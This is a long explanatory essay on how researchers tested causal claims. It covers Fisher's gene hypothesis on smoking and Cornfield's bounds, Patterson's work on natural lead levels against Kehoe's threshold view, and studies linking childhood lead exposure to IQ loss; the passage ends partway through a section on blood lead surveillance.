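In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and the leading statistician of his time, argued that a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. Smokers would then get more lung cancer even if smoking were harmless. He cited German data in which identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that inheritance influenced the habit.

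Better interviews or longer follow-up could not answer this objection. A randomised trial could, because chance would spread the gene evenly between smokers and non-smokers, but nobody could assign teenagers to smoke for forty years. In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues asked what such a gene would have to be like to explain the link with lung cancer.

Suppose that smoking does nothing and the gene does all the harm. Let a be the lung cancer rate among people with the gene and b the rate among people without it. Let p be the share of smokers who carry the gene and q the share of non-smokers who do. The relative risk that researchers would observe is then

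R = [b + p(a − b)] / [b + q(a − b)]

If b is zero, nobody without the gene gets lung cancer, and R equals p / q. If b is greater than zero, it adds the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction larger than 1, which brings the fraction closer to 1. So R cannot exceed p / q. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

The gene must also raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. The rate among smokers cannot be higher than a, and the rate among non-smokers cannot be lower than b, so R cannot exceed a / b.

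Even a powerful gene would usually produce much less than a ninefold risk. Suppose it raises the yearly rate from 10 to 100 per 100,000, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry it. The rate would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 among smokers and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 among non-smokers, a relative risk of only 2.9. Even for a stronger gene, a ninefold risk would require at least 90% of smokers to carry it if 10% of non-smokers did, and would be impossible if 12% of non-smokers did.

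The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) explains that later statisticians combined them into a stricter limit. A gene that just met both conditions, nine times as common among smokers and raising the risk ninefold, would produce a relative risk of at most 4.8. If the two ratios were equal, each would have to be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold risk.

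The argument does not rule out such a gene, or a weaker one that explains part of the association. But Fisher had no evidence of a gene anywhere near strong enough to explain all of it, and the gene would also have to be more common among people who smoked more. To explain the 1956 rates, it would have to be at least 7 times as common among light smokers as among non-smokers, and at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers.

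Fisher's hypothesis also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common, since genes do not spread through a population in a few decades. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that this trend is what defeated the hypothesis in the 1950s. On its own, the trend was weaker evidence than this suggests, because someone could still have proposed that a gene explained the difference between smokers and non-smokers while another new exposure explained the rise, though they would have needed separate evidence for that exposure.

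Confounders affected some of the study's other results. Among the doctors, smokers had higher death rates from cirrhosis of the liver, suicide and poisoning, which Doll and colleagues thought might reflect drinking and personality. The effect on the total was small, with accidents, injury and poisoning making up less than 3% of the excess deaths among cigarette smokers in the fifty-year results.

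### Twins and people who stopped

Identical twins allow a direct test of Fisher's idea, because they share their genes. If a gene caused both the habit and the disease, a twin who smoked should be no more likely to get lung cancer than a co-twin who did not. Researchers studied pairs in which only one twin smoked and found more lung cancer among the smokers. Such pairs are uncommon, and lung cancer develops slowly. The result came in 1996, decades too late to influence the debate.

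People who gave up smoking provided evidence much sooner. Stopping does not change a person's genes, so if a gene caused the cancer, former smokers would have the same risk as people who kept smoking. By 1956 Doll and Hill had found lower lung cancer death rates among doctors who had stopped, especially those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. The fifty-year results show the same pattern for deaths from all causes. Stopping at about age 60 gained about 3 years of life, stopping at about 50 gained about 6, at about 40 about 9, and at about 30 about 10.

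A defender of Fisher could reply that people who manage to stop smoking may differ from those who do not, perhaps even genetically. Many of the doctors gave up during the study, and Doll and Peto (1976), in the twenty-year *Mortality in relation to smoking*, found that lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors as a group, while other cancers did not. This helps to answer the objection because the comparison covers everyone in the study, whether or not they stopped.

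Another bias makes quitting smoking look less useful than it is. Some men quit because they were already ill, and their deaths raised the death rate among former smokers. Among men aged 55 to 64, those who had just quit died at a somewhat higher rate than those who continued to smoke.

### Research by the tobacco industry

The American Tobacco Company produced two studies of its own workers, who smoked heavily, and found no excess deaths among them compared with the general population. This appeared to contradict the other cohort studies, but workers are usually healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and this difference can hide a harm. The general population also contained many smokers. The company's researchers did not know which workers smoked, so they could not compare smokers with non-smokers among the workers.

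*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how the committee that reviewed the evidence for the US government in 1964 rejected both studies for "major defects". In the seven other cohorts it considered, smokers died of lung cancer at 4.9 to 20.2 times the rate of non-smokers.

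## Lead: finding the natural level

Researchers could compare smokers with people who had never smoked, but in the 1950s they had no unexposed group for lead, because everyone took some in from car exhaust, food tins, paint and pipes. Doctors recognised severe lead poisoning and regarded the smaller amounts in everyone else as normal. Clair Patterson, a geochemist trying to find the age of the Earth, was the first to challenge that view effectively.

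### Too much lead in the zircons

Uranium decays into lead at known rates, so the proportions of the two in a mineral show how old it is. As a graduate student in Chicago after the war, Patterson measured the lead in zircons, crystals about the size of a pinhead, while his colleague George Tilton measured the uranium. They knew the rock's age, so Patterson could calculate how much lead he should find and in what mixture of isotopes (atoms of one element with different masses). He kept getting the wrong answer. In interviews with Shirley Cohen, published after his death as *Duck Soup and Lead* (Patterson and Cohen, 1997), he recalled tracing the error to lead "coming from everywhere", including hair and clothing.

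Patterson moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952 and built a clean laboratory there. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes its filtered air, gowns and masks, and water and reagents purified of lead. Patterson distrusted commercial chemicals, so he redistilled them himself. He later found a thousand times less lead in polar snow than in the "pure" water that most laboratories used, so a chemist who treated that water as lead-free could not have measured the lead in the snow.

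The precautions let him measure lead from a meteorite that formed at about the same time as the Earth. In 1956 he put the Earth's age at 4.55 billion years, according to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*.

### Isotope dilution and blanks

Patterson measured lead by isotope dilution. In this method, the chemist adds a known amount of a single lead isotope, called the spike, and calculates the amount of lead in the sample from how much the spike changes the mixture's isotope ratios.

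Suppose that ordinary lead has two atoms of lead-208 for every atom of lead-206, which is roughly true. The chemist dissolves the sample and adds 90 billion atoms of pure lead-206. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, then finds half as many atoms of lead-208 as of lead-206. If the sample held x billion atoms of lead-206, it also held 2x billion of lead-208, so

2x / (x + 90) = 0.5

This gives x = 30. The sample held 30 billion atoms of lead-206 and 60 billion of lead-208.

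Once the spike has mixed in, the chemist can lose most of the lead without affecting the result, because the ratio stays the same in what remains. But any ordinary lead that gets in from the air or a beaker is counted as part of the sample. If 10 billion atoms of lead-206 and 20 billion of lead-208 get in, the ratio becomes 80/130, or about 0.62, and the calculated total for the two isotopes rises from 90 billion to 120 billion.

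Chemists therefore also run blanks, taking the spike through the whole procedure without a sample. Here the blank would show the extra 30 billion atoms, and the chemist could subtract them. This works only if the contamination is steady and fairly small compared with the lead in the sample. Otherwise the chemist has to clean the laboratory, as Patterson did.

### Kehoe's case for a normal level

In 1923, companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking. After at least 13 workers died at plants that made the additive, the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate, promised there that sales would stop if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how an expert committee then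 found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". The committee wanted the research to continue, but the Public Health Service left it to the industry.

Kehoe became the leading American authority on lead. He maintained that soil, plants and animals all contain lead, so people have always absorbed it. He measured the lead in volunteers' food and excreta and concluded that the body usually gets rid of as much as it takes in. He also thought lead was harmful only above a threshold. In infants and young children, he had found no poisoning below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Most people had far less, so he saw no reasonable basis for anxiety about lead in the air.

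Kehoe had some evidence for this. In the 1920s, prominent specialists believed that only people with industrial exposure had lead in their bodies, because the methods of the time missed small amounts. He used more sensitive methods and found lead in ordinary people too, and others confirmed his finding.

But to show that this lead was natural, he needed to test people whom industry had not exposed. His first comparison group worked at a tetraethyl lead plant in Dayton, Ohio, but did not handle the additive. When critics objected, he tested people in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. Needleman points out, however, that he had also found lead in their dishes. Lead in his laboratory's air and reagents raised his readings further.

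The threshold also looked plausible because there was no unexposed group for comparison. If typical amounts of lead slightly harmed everyone, Kehoe could not have discovered this by comparing poisoned people with people who seemed healthy.

Few others could look for a better comparison. Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, and that makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for it. According to Nriagu, the industry had also built the laboratory and paid nearly all of Kehoe's salary. Nriagu and Needleman both admired Patterson and are harsh about Kehoe, but Kehoe himself said who paid for the research.

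### "Typical" and "natural" lead

In a September 1965 paper, Patterson objected to the word "normal". He called people's lead levels at the time "typical" and reserved "natural" for the levels they would have had before mining and smelting.

He had no uncontaminated people to measure, so he estimated the natural amount of lead from chemistry. Plants and animals need calcium, and they less readily take up heavier metals that resemble it. Barium is one of these metals, and its ratio to calcium falls about a hundredfold between rocks and the human body. Lead also tends to follow calcium, mostly into bone, so its ratio should have fallen similarly, but it was about the same in people as in rocks.

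Patterson gave figures for this argument in *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s. Soil has about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead, and he estimated that an uncontaminated mammal would have 500,000 times as much. An adult's body contains about a kilogram of calcium, which would imply about 2 milligrams of lead. The typical American had 200 to 400 milligrams, at least 100 times the estimated natural amount. He checked the estimate against other metals near lead in the periodic table.

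Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, gives his estimates of how much lead people absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural (micrograms) | Typical (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco, 1½ packs a day | none | 10 |

So a non-smoker in a city absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead, a third of it from the air. Air contributed this much because the body absorbs about 40% of inhaled lead but only about 5% of swallowed lead. Kehoe's experiments had compared the lead in food with the lead in excreta and left out inhaled lead. Some of his subjects apparently smoked, so they may have been storing lead even when they seemed to excrete as much as they ate.

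Patterson also had evidence about where the lead came from. The ratio of lead-206 to lead-207 varies between ores, so it can indicate the source of the lead in a sample. Murozumi and Patterson's *Concentration of Common Lead in Greenland Snow* lists a ratio of 1.145 for petrol from the American West Coast, 1.154 for the air there and 1.144 for snow from 7,000 feet up Mount Lassen in northern California, far from heavy traffic. Sediment that had settled off the same coast long before industry had a ratio of 1.197.

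He put the natural level of lead in air at 0.5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per cubic metre, against more than 1,000 in cities at the time. His estimate of a 2,000-fold rise has held up fairly well. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, says that leaded petrol, at the peak of its use, raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

The average American had about 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Patterson put the natural level below 1, while doctors recognised poisoning at about 50 to 80. He concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

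This went further than his evidence. A hundred times the natural amount is not necessarily harmful, and Patterson had not studied the health of people with typical levels. He had shown that those levels were not natural, so Kehoe could not call them safe on that ground. Researchers would still have to look for harm directly, and they later did so in children.

### The reaction to the paper

Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, recommended publication, partly so that readers could see Patterson's faults. He granted that people had changed the mineral content of their surroundings and their own bodies, but thought the body seemed able to adapt to the extra lead. Patterson replied that humans could not have evolved such a defence in only a few thousand years of exposure.

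Kehoe and Patterson also disagreed about whether lead in the air was increasing. Kehoe told the Senate subcommittee that it had fallen in Cincinnati since the Second World War, despite the growth in traffic. Patterson cited figures from a separate national network that showed a rise there. Needleman explains that Kehoe's early samples had come more often from industrial sites, so moving to other sites could have lowered the measured levels even if the air had not changed.

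California's health department reversed its position on lead without new measurements. In 1965, working with the lead industry, it had found no link between lead in city air and lead in people's blood. By Patterson's account, it looked at the same data again after he lobbied the governor, and in 1967 it accepted that leaded petrol had raised both.

The American Petroleum Institute stopped funding Patterson's research. Oil companies had been paying for his work on ocean sediments because they hoped it would help them find oil, but it had led him to trace lead pollution to their petrol. The Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him either.

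### Lead in Greenland ice

Scientists could measure the natural level directly in polar ice, because snow carries lead down from the air and each year's layer buries the one before.

The first attempt showed how easily the samples could pick up lead. In 1964, the researchers collected new snow from two places a few miles apart at Camp Century in Greenland. The snow they fetched on foot contained 700 nanograms of lead per kilogram, while the snow they towed back behind a petrol-driven vehicle contained 2,500. The vehicle had put about a million times as much lead into the surrounding air as the snow contained.

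For the next attempt, teams used electric chainsaws to dig a sloping shaft 300 feet deep, through about 200 years of snow. They wore plastic suits and gloves, cut blocks from side tunnels with acid-cleaned tools, and sealed them in plastic drums within moments. *The Possibility of Measuring Variations in the Intensity of Worldwide Lead Smelting*, by Murozumi, Chow and Patterson, summarises the main results, which appeared in 1969. Lead in the snow rose about fourfold between 1750 and 1940, then another two- to threefold by the mid-1960s. The first rise fitted the growth of smelting, and the second fitted the growth of leaded petrol. Dust and sea salt did not increase over the same period, and the snow contained too little of either to account for the lead.

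The curve is rough. Each sample covered about a year and a half, and winter snow contains more lead than autumn snow, so the readings depended partly on which seasons a sample included.

The oldest ice, from about 800 BC, gave the lowest reading, and the researchers suspected that most of the lead in it had come from their own drums and bottles. Traffic fumes had coated these containers with lead while they were being transported from the factory. Even after careful cleaning, the containers added about 0.05 micrograms of lead to a 50-litre sample, and the analysis added another 0.1. The researchers expected the same volume of snow from the Middle Ages to contain only about 0.05 micrograms, so they still could not measure it.

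Patterson estimated that even the snow of 1750 contained about 25 times the natural amount of lead. Anyone who had taken the start of the Industrial Revolution as the baseline would have calculated a rise of about 12-fold instead of 300-fold.

### Why other laboratories found too much lead

In the 1970s other laboratories reported 45 and 70 nanograms of lead per kilogram in Greenland ice from before 1900, and no increase before that date. If these measurements were right, far more lead came from natural sources than Patterson believed.

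Ng and Patterson, in *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice* (1981), tested similar drilled cores, between 1,500 and 5,500 years old. They chiselled off thin layers from the outside towards the centre. They found about a million nanograms of lead per kilogram on the surface of the Greenland cores and as little as 1.4 at the centre. Drilling had contaminated the outside, and some of that lead had moved inwards, so even 1.4 was an upper limit for the original ice. Ng (1982) gave similar figures in a thesis and concluded that the higher results were wrong.

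Contamination can also hide a trend. Suppose lead in the snow rises from 1 to 10 nanograms per kilogram, but drilling and handling add 50 to every sample. The laboratory will measure 51 and 60, so a tenfold rise will look like a rise of about 18%.

The same problem affected measurements of food. *Lead in Albacore* (Settle and Patterson, 1980) reported that canned tuna had 10,000 times the natural concentration of lead, much of it from the solder in the cans. Comparing canned tuna with fresh tuna should have revealed the excess, but other laboratories had contaminated their fresh samples during analysis. If fresh tuna has 1 unit of lead and canned tuna has 10,000, a laboratory that accidentally adds 10,000 units to each sample will find only about twice as much lead in the canned tuna.

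Experiments on living cells had this weakness too, because researchers had unknowingly used reagents, nutrients and control samples that contained far more lead than is natural. Settle and Patterson therefore argued that nobody had yet observed how cells behave at natural lead levels.

### Lead in ancient skeletons

Settle and Patterson also reported that the skeletons of typical Americans contained 500 times as much lead as the bones of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier. But buried bone can take up lead from moisture in the soil, which makes the natural level look too high.

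Patterson, Ericson and colleagues (1991), in *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens*, tried to remove this error. They measured lead in the teeth, thigh bones and ribs of 23 Native Americans who had lived 700 to 1,000 years ago at Malibu, on the Californian coast, and at a desert site in Arizona. They used barium to help judge how much of the lead had seeped in from the soil. Too much had seeped into the bones from both sites and the teeth from Arizona for them to be useful. In the tooth enamel from Malibu, about a third of the lead had built up during the people's lives. From this they estimated that the human body naturally holds 40 micrograms of lead, a thousandth of the 40 milligrams in a modern American.

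The ratio was now 1,000, ten times Patterson's 1965 estimate. His estimate of the natural burden had fallen fiftyfold, from 2 milligrams, while the modern figure had fallen at least fivefold. The revised natural figure depends on ten people from one site and a large correction, so it is much less certain than the finding that modern people have far more lead than their ancestors.

### The Black Death and Roman lead

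Researchers have since used ice to study lead pollution from long before the Industrial Revolution. *Next-generation ice core technology reveals true minimum natural levels of lead* (More, 2017) studied a core from the Colle Gnifetti glacier in the Alps, using a laser to analyse layers so thin that one year's ice gave several readings. Lead fell to what the researchers considered natural levels only once in about 2,000 years, between 1349 and 1353. *Harvard, UMaine study challenges assumptions about 'natural' lead levels* (University of Maine) reports that, according to written records, mining nearly stopped in those years, when the Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe.

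According to the abstract Bohleber co-wrote, lead dropped below the instrument's detection limit, to a tenth of what earlier studies had considered low. The researchers concluded that the natural level in air is essentially zero. A reading below the detection limit cannot establish that. Hinkley (2018), in *Comment on "Next-Generation Ice Core Technology Reveals True Minimum Natural Levels"*, also objected that they first had to consider lead from volcanoes and natural dust, and the evidence from isotopes. Bindler (2018), in another comment, pointed out that researchers had been documenting old European lead pollution in lake mud and peat for four decades. The drop during the plague is still good evidence that medieval mining supplied much of the lead in the air.

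Cosmos' *Arctic ice reveals 1500 years of progress and pollution* reports that lead in Arctic ice rose 250- to 300-fold between the early Middle Ages and the 1970s. Lead levels have since fallen by more than 80%, but are still about 60 times as high as in the early Middle Ages.

The Romans had polluted the air too, by smelting lead ores for silver. *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2025) measured Roman-era lead in three Arctic ice cores and used a model of winds and rainfall to estimate that the smelters released 3,000 to 4,200 tonnes a year at the height of the empire. That was enough to add about 1 nanogram per cubic metre to the air over the empire's European part. Using modern relationships between lead in air, lead in blood and intelligence, the paper concluded that this raised young children's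 blood lead by about 2.4 micrograms per decilitre and lowered average IQ by 2.5 to 3 points.

The estimate of emissions is firmer than the estimate of IQ. City air in 1960s America contained about a thousand times as much lead as the Romans added, yet the average American's blood lead was only about ten times the estimated Roman increase. The IQ estimate therefore depends heavily on how steeply blood lead rises when there is very little lead in the air. Teeth from 173 people of the Roman period suggest heavy exposure, with only seven people below the average blood level that McConnell and colleagues calculated. But Romans also took in lead from dishes, pipes and cosmetics, and the teeth do not show how much came from the air.

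The natural level is also unsettled. McConnell and colleagues used 1 microgram per decilitre, based on teeth from 11 Neolithic people. Young American children averaged 0.8 between 2011 and 2016, which would put them slightly below the natural level. That is hard to reconcile with Patterson's skeletons, which imply a natural level far below anything found in modern people. If he was right, the Roman children started from a lower level, and the estimated IQ loss would change, because each extra microgram appears to do more damage when blood lead is low.

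## Lead: finding small losses of intelligence in children

Patterson had shown that typical lead levels were far from natural, but Kehoe could still have been right that they did no harm. To find out, researchers had to look for subclinical harm, which is damage too slight for a doctor to diagnose in one person but measurable across many people.

### Why clinics could not find it

In the 1960s, American doctors saw childhood lead poisoning as an emergency. Thousands of children a year were hospitalised with lead encephalopathy, a severe brain disease, and about one in four died (Lanphear, 2007, *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning*). Before 1970, officials considered exposure excessive only at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) or more, a level at which children often had colic or anaemia. A child with 30 µg/dL usually seemed well, so a doctor had little reason to order a test.

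Suppose lead had lowered that child's IQ by five points. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, the typical spread between people, at 15. A child who scores 97 instead of 102 looks ordinary, and nobody knows what the score would have been without the lead. The same child could easily score five points higher or lower on another day.

In a large enough group these individual differences average out. If two groups have n children each, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 15 × √(2/n). Five points is twice that error when n is 72. So about 70 children with high lead and 70 with low lead could be enough if the groups are alike in everything else that affects IQ, which is much harder to achieve than finding enough children.

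*Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) was an early attempt to find these losses, in children living near a large smelter. The examiners did not know which children had more lead. The 46 children with blood lead levels of 40 to 68 µg/dL had no symptoms, but they averaged 95 on the non-verbal part of the IQ test, compared with 103 for 78 similar children with less lead. The comparison group still averaged 27 µg/dL, so the study could not show what effect that amount had.

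### Milk teeth as a record of exposure

Herbert Needleman, the paediatrician and psychiatrist who later wrote about Patterson and Kehoe, became interested in lead poisoning at a clinic in North Philadelphia. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, he met a likeable teenager there who struggled with words and ideas, and wondered how many such patients had undiagnosed lead poisoning.

Needleman could not use a blood test to measure a child's past exposure, because blood lead falls after exposure ends. A seven-year-old with a low reading might have had a high one at two. Bone stores lead for much longer, but he could not reasonably take bone samples from healthy children. Teeth also store lead, and children start shedding them at about the age when they start school. In a pilot study published in 1972, he found nearly five times as much lead in 69 teeth from inner-city Philadelphia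 as in 40 from the suburbs.

Between 1975 and 1978, he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston. They measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, and chose the children with the highest and lowest levels for further tests. They left out children with a past diagnosis of lead poisoning, a head injury, a low birth weight or a first language other than English. The main analysis compared 58 high-lead children with 100 low-lead children.

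*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (1979) reports that the high-lead group scored about 4.5 IQ points lower on average than the low-lead group. The high-lead group also scored lower on attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables could account for the differences.

Teachers, who did not know the lead results, had also answered 11 questions about the behaviour of each of the 2,146 children whose teeth the researchers analysed, such as whether the child was easily distracted or could follow a sequence of directions. Poor ratings became more common as tooth lead increased, across the whole range of exposure. This pattern did not depend on which children the researchers had chosen for IQ tests, although family poverty could produce a similar one.

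The study examined lead exposure that was considered low at the time. The high-lead children's blood had averaged about 35 µg/dL, ten times the level at which American health authorities now consider a child's exposure unusually high.

### Objections to the tooth study

Children with high lead levels tended to have fathers of lower socioeconomic status and mothers who were younger and had less schooling (O'Connor, 2023, *Scientists Correlate Lead Exposure with Intelligence*). Needleman had adjusted for such differences, but his critics thought the adjustments were inadequate. The most persistent critic was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who in 1974 had herself reported a link between lead and lower IQ but later thought any effect at low levels was minimal.

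Ernhart also objected that Needleman had excluded about 100 children from his final results. Joel Schwartz, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put them back in, added other variables, and told Education Week (1992) that the conclusions still held. Needleman himself answered that his computer program had applied the exclusions by fixed rules. The code shows that he did not remove children one by one after seeing their scores, but he could still have chosen the rules after seeing the scores, so Schwartz's reanalysis is the better answer.

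A third objection was that Needleman had run so many tests that some were likely to show a difference by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 unrelated tests of a harmless substance would give one false alarm on average. Chance is a poor explanation for the teachers' ratings, because the high-lead group did significantly worse on nine of the 11 questions, even allowing for the correlation between a teacher's answers about the same child. Chance is harder to rule out for the IQ result alone. With groups of 58 and 100 children, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a gap of 4.5 points needed confirmation from other studies.

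The dispute then led to an accusation of misconduct. In 1990 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, spent two days examining Needleman's printouts as defence witnesses in a lawsuit over lead pollution in Utah. A law firm that had represented makers of lead additives sent the two psychologists' criticisms to the National Institutes of Health, which had the University of Pittsburgh investigate. *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (Needleman, 1992) is his account of the case. A first panel found no evidence of fraud but could not rule out misrepresentation. Needleman demanded and got a public hearing, and in May 1992 the hearing board unanimously cleared him of misconduct.

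The federal Office of Research Integrity finished its own review in 1994 and also found no misconduct. But it concluded that he had misdescribed his methods and published incorrectly plotted graphs, and it told him to submit corrections to the journals, as Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column*.

Ernhart acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money from a lead industry group for about six years. Needleman campaigned for stricter limits and had refused to give the industry his data, though he shared them with other scientists. Neither fact shows who was right about lead's effect on children. An EPA advisory committee had examined much the same criticisms in the 1980s and accepted the link between lead and IQ after reanalyses, including one by the agency's own policy office.

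### Seven cohorts together

Meanwhile, researchers in several countries had begun cohort studies that measured children's blood lead repeatedly from birth or infancy and tested their IQ later. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) combined data on 1,333 children from seven of these studies. Four were in American cities, and the others were in Mexico City, Port Pirie in Australia, and Yugoslavia.

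The researchers adjusted for the study site, the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for the care and stimulation the child received at home. They estimated that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL went with a loss of 6.9 IQ points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 9.4. More than half of this loss came below 10 µg/dL:

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated loss of IQ points | Loss per µg/dL |
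|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

These figures come from a curve on which a rise in blood lead from a to b lowers IQ by 2.7 × ln(b / a) points, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling therefore lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 15 to 30. The curve cannot be right all the way down to zero, because any rise from zero would then cause an infinite loss. Only about 5% of the children had less than 2.4 µg/dL when they took the IQ test, so the data provide little evidence about lower levels.

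The researchers also fitted a separate straight line for the 103 children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 µg/dL. In this group, IQ fell by 2.94 points for each additional µg/dL, compared with 0.16 points among the other children. But the confidence interval for the low-lead group ran from 0.71 to 5.16 points, and 69 of the 103 children came from one city, Rochester in New York State. When the researchers divided the children at 10 µg/dL instead, the difference between the two slopes was no longer statistically significant. There is good evidence of a loss below 10 µg/dL, but its size per µg/dL is much less certain.

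Confounding accounted for much of the raw association. When the researchers adjusted only for study site, the coefficient was 4.66. Adjusting for family factors and birth weight as well lowered it to 2.7, a drop of about 42%. Better measures of home life might have lowered it further. But lead may also have reduced some mothers' IQs, in which case adjusting for the mother's IQ could have removed part of the real effect.

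Ernhart had run one of the seven cohorts and was originally an investigator on the pooled study. In her letter *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she objected that her former colleagues had chosen the blood test nearest the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ. She thought this association might reflect family circumstances at that age that they had not fully controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that all the investigators, including Ernhart, had agreed beforehand to choose the test this way.

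A rule agreed in advance can still favour the largest estimate. Across the middle 90% of exposures, the estimated loss was 7.1 IQ points with the chosen measure, about 6 with either peak or lifetime average blood lead, and 4.4 with blood lead in early childhood. All four measures indicated harm over this range, but Ernhart pointed out that three of them showed no significant association among the children with the least lead.

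The paper also contained mistakes. In an *Erratum*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues explained that they had used the Boston children's scores on the non-verbal part of the IQ test instead of the full test, and had incorrectly converted some of those children's blood-lead values. These mistakes cannot have produced the main result, because the association was present without any Boston data. The researchers had already repeated the analysis seven times, leaving out a different cohort each time, and the coefficient had stayed between 2.36 and 2.94.

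Newer studies deal with confounding differently, by using changes in exposure that parents did not choose. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes of school-age children* describes three studies of public programmes that screen homes for exposed lead paint, and reports that they found that lead caused harm. Experiments on rodents and monkeys also support a causal link, though they cannot be used to estimate how many IQ points a child loses.

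### What a loss of five points does to a population

If children's IQs follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, is two standard deviations below the average. About 2.3% of children score lower. If every child loses five points, the average falls to 95, the threshold is only 1.67 standard deviations below it, and about 4.8% of children score below 70.

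The number of children scoring below 70 rises from about 23,000 to about 48,000, and the number scoring above 130 falls from about 23,000 to about 10,000. Yet without the lead, the 25,000 children who drop below 70 would all have scored between 70 and 75, and a psychologist who met one of them could not tell that lead had made the difference.

The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. But exposure varies, and the children with the most lead often have other disadvantages, so the increase at the bottom could be larger.

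School records might not reveal the change either. Test makers periodically reset the average score to 100 using a new sample of children. If that whole generation had lost five points, the reset would hide the loss.

### The blood survey of 1976 to 1980

To learn how much lead American children had in their blood, the government needed a sample that did not depend on which children doctors chose to test. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey examines people chosen to represent the whole country. Its second round, from 1976 to 1980, measured blood lead, largely thanks to the government scientist Kathryn Mahaffey, according to her obituary, *Kathryn R. Mahaffey* (2009). The results implied that more than 600,000 young children had blood lead levels of 30 µg/dL or higher, far more children than specialists had expected.

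During the survey's four years, the United States was reducing the lead in petrol, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars had begun to use. The amount of lead used in petrol fell by about half, and average blood lead fell by more than a third.

The removal of lead from petrol may not explain the whole fall, because food manufacturers were also using less lead solder in cans. But blood lead fell among adults as well as children, which counts against house paint as the explanation, since it is mainly small children who swallow paint dust and flakes. The decline continued as lead disappeared from petrol. *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)* gives an average for American children of 13.7 µg/dL in 1976 and 3.2 in 1994, and attributes the fall largely to the removal of lead from petrol. On the pooled study's curve, that fall corresponds to a gain of about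 four IQ points per child.

Officials lowered the blood lead level they considered excessive in children from 60 µg/dL to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. The average child in 1976 had too much lead by the 1991 standard.

### Estimates of the total loss

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a 2022 estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. The same study estimated that more than 170 million of these people had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as children. That was the official level of concern in 2015, but the limits in force when most of them were growing up were far higher.

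The total depends on several assumptions. National blood measurements began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier levels from how much leaded petrol Americans had used. They then converted blood lead into IQ points using earlier studies, and assumed that the losses were permanent. If confounding has inflated the estimated loss per microgram by a quarter, the total is also too high by a quarter.

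Some of the damage may appear only in old age. The same paper cites a recent conference abstract by Brown and colleagues, which links high levels of lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to memory problems half a century later. This evidence is preliminary, and lead in the air is a cruder measure of a person's exposure than lead in their teeth or blood.

The American estimate also leaves out most of the world. According to a United Nations report cited in *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life*, 92% of deaths attributable to lead occur in low- and middle-income countries.

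### Lead surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Fieldwork for the American blood survey stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, partway through a survey cycle, and resumed in 2021. The series for children aged one to five in EPA's *Biomonitoring* (2023) ends at that interruption.

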